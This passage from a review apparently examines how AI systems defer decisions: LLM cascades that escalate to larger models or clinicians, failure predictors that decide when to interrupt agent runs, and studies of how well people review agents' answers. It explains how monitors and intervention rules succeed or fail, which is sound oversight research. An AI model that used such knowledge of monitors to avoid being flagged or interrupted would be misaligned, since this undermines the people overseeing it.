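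A cascade tries a larger model before a person. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested one that starts with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters and can pass questions to one of 8 billion. It works in four steps:

1. The small model answers, and a judge gives the probability that the answer is correct, using the YES/NO method.
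2. A Bayesian logistic regression recalibrates that probability with 100 labelled answers, as in GLEAN. Its average estimate is the confidence, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty.
3. If the uncertainty is high, the question goes to a person. Otherwise, the system accepts the answer if the confidence is high and passes the question to the large model if it is low.
4. The system accepts the large model's answer unless the uncertainty about that answer is high, in which case a person takes over.

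The last step can accept answers that are probably wrong, because the standard deviation measures the uncertainty in the calibrator's probability estimate, not how likely the answer is to be wrong. If the calibrator gives the large model a 40% chance of being right, with a low standard deviation, the system accepts the answer, whereas Chow's rule would defer it at the costs above. The standard deviation tends to be larger for probabilities near 0.5, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

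The thresholds adapt during use to minimise

$$P(\text{accepted error}) + \lambda_c\, E[\text{computing cost}] + \lambda_a\, P(\text{deferral}).$$

The experiments set $\lambda_a$ to 0.1, the sum of the 5% human error and 5% relative review cost in the hospital example. But this penalty is the same for every question, and the method assumes that each deferral reveals the true answer. In practice, a reviewer's mistake would become a false label for later updates.

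Over 1,000 questions, the cascade had a lower cumulative risk than either model alone on two sets of school science questions and on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. On MedQA, the advantage was unclear. Fanconi and van der Schaar also measured how much accuracy the cascade gained per unit of extra computation, compared with switching to the large model. With the large model as judge, the cascade's gain per unit was 118% higher on the easier science questions and 38% higher on the harder ones. The evidence that a cascade saves computation is weakest on the two medical sets, where the differences were 6% and −4%, with standard errors of about 9 to 10 points.

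### When to interrupt a run

Deferral can also happen while an agent is still working. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model passes individual decisions to a larger one when it is uncertain, in simulated worlds where actions have irreversible effects. But the probability that a run will fail isn't enough to decide whether to interrupt it.

Suppose two runs each have a 30% chance of failing. In the first, the agent may have opened the wrong file, which a person can easily correct afterwards. In the second, the agent is about to email test results to what may be the wrong patient. Only the second clearly needs an interruption. Lin and colleagues express the difference as the intervention advantage,

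$$A_i(h_t) = E[U \mid \text{intervention } i, h_t] - E[U \mid \text{continue}, h_t],$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and $U$ is the utility of the outcome. If $U$ includes the cost of intervening, an intervention is worthwhile when its advantage is positive.

The advantage of deferring to a person changes during a run. Waiting provides more evidence about whether the agent needs help, but the agent may meanwhile take an irreversible action that the person can't fix. A person who takes over later must also work out what the agent has already done, and perhaps undo some of it. Before the run, a developer can require the agent to get permission for whole classes of irreversible actions, which is a safeguard that doesn't depend on estimating any of this well.

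Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured the advantage directly in ALFWorld. They replayed runs to the same point, then tried continuing, handing over to an idealised expert, and quitting. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. So a high predicted risk meant the agent shouldn't continue, but gave little indication of whether help would be useful.

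Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't reduce the average utility lost by acting on it, which stayed at 0.318. In a separate comparison, Zhang, Wan and colleagues kept the features and the model the same and changed only what the model learned to predict. The utility loss was 0.513 when the model predicted failure and 0.094 when it predicted the utility of handing over the case.

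They then tested the idea on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when needed:

| Rule for handing over | Runs handed over | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure risk | 48% | 37% |
| Learned from the outcomes of each option | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

The learned rule outperformed the risk threshold in all six repetitions. However, its average utility was only 0.03 higher than quitting every task immediately, because a failure lowered utility as much as a success raised it. The gains were also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was having the same model check its answer. The method needs an environment that developers can replay, so they can't use it to try several options on one real patient.

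An interruption can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, call the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues the recovery rate, $r$, and the share of successful runs that it ruins the disruption rate, $d$. Intervening raises the success rate only if the agent's failure rate without intervention exceeds

$$\frac{d}{r+d}.$$

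The failure predictor had an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, these interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to at most 38.5%, while GLM-4.7's fell by 0 to 4 percentage points.

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate was 56%. At those rates, intervening should help if more than 82% of runs fail. About 89% failed, and the best statistically significant gain on the full set of 202 tasks was 2.8 points. The formula correctly predicted that intervening would help, but the pilot's estimate of the disruption rate is rough because a pilot of this size contains only about five successful runs per repetition.

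In these experiments, help came from a model, an idealised expert or an automatic warning. A human reviewer would have different recovery and disruption rates, which a hospital would have to measure itself.

### How well people review agents' answers

GLEAN's clinician study shows that experts liked the system, but it doesn't show that the system improved their decisions. Zhang and colleagues had three clinicians review 50 diagnostic trajectories, some correct and some incorrect. For each step, the clinicians saw the patient data, the agent's reasoning and action, and GLEAN's confidence and uncertainty scores. They marked the first error and the step that led to the right diagnosis, if there was one, and rated the scores.

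The clinicians rated GLEAN's overall usefulness at 4.67 out of 5. Ratings of individual trajectories averaged 4.36 for how easy the scores were to interpret and 4.12 for clinical usefulness. Agreement on diagnostic errors was 0.78 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One comment was that the scores helped "to know where to review".

Every clinician saw the scores on every trajectory, so there is no comparison group that reviewed without them. The scores may have increased agreement by drawing all three clinicians to the same steps. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the clinicians' judgements were correct, so there is no human error rate to use in Chow's rule. The sample also included trajectories with high confidence, which a hospital would normally accept without review.

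In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built a display that selects the web pages behind a web agent's answer and highlights the relevant parts. The pages are live, with the agent's search terms and filters restored, so a user can correct a wrong filter directly. The selection saves reading, since only about a quarter of the steps in 96 recorded runs mattered for checking the answer. The display found 86% of the relevant pages, and 80% of the pages it selected were relevant.

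Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They alternated between HANSEL and a standard interface with source links, and could see the full list of steps in both:

| | HANSEL | Standard interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the final answer was correct | 130 s | 168 s |
| Correct after checking, all answers | 46 of 56 | 42 of 56 |
| Correct after checking, agent right | 27 of 28 | 25 of 28 |
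| Correct after checking, agent wrong | 19 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| User's confidence, out of 7 | 6.05 | 4.82 |

HANSEL saved time, but the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Even with its help, people failed to give the right answer in about a third of the cases where the agent was wrong. A good verifier sends reviewers mostly wrong answers, which would raise their error rate. If reviewers performed like the people using HANSEL, they would make errors on 9% of deferred cases if the agent were wrong on 20% of them, and on 21% if it were wrong on 60%. Expert clinicians may do better than these participants, but their error rate should depend on the mix of cases in the same way.

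The participants' confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy. Some used the highlighted pages to start their own check. Others confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted the answer without examining those actions carefully. Zhang, Hwang and Nam see a risk of over-trust and suggest flagging uncertain steps or requiring people to inspect certain evidence before accepting an answer.

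A displayed probability could have a similar effect. At a threshold of 0.90, a deferred diagnosis may have a confidence of 0.85, which sounds reassuring even though the hospital deferred the case because the diagnosis was too risky to accept. Suppose clinicians working independently are wrong on 10% of deferred cases and the agent is wrong on half. If the clinicians simply adopt the agent's answer in a quarter of cases, their error rate doubles to 20%. Neither study measured this effect, because GLEAN's clinicians always saw the scores and HANSEL displayed evidence instead of a probability.

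Reviewers can keep their judgement independent by recording a diagnosis before they see the agent's answer. The hospital can then combine the two judgements by a fixed rule. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* tested one such rule on past mammograms, taking the union of the radiologist's and the AI's decisions in uncertain cases. AUROC rose from 0.83 for unaided radiologists to 0.88. The 0.88 covers all cases, so it doesn't show how accurate the combined decisions were on the uncertain ones.

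A hospital could test whether showing the AI's confidence helps its own clinicians by hiding it on a random half of deferred cases and comparing the error rates.
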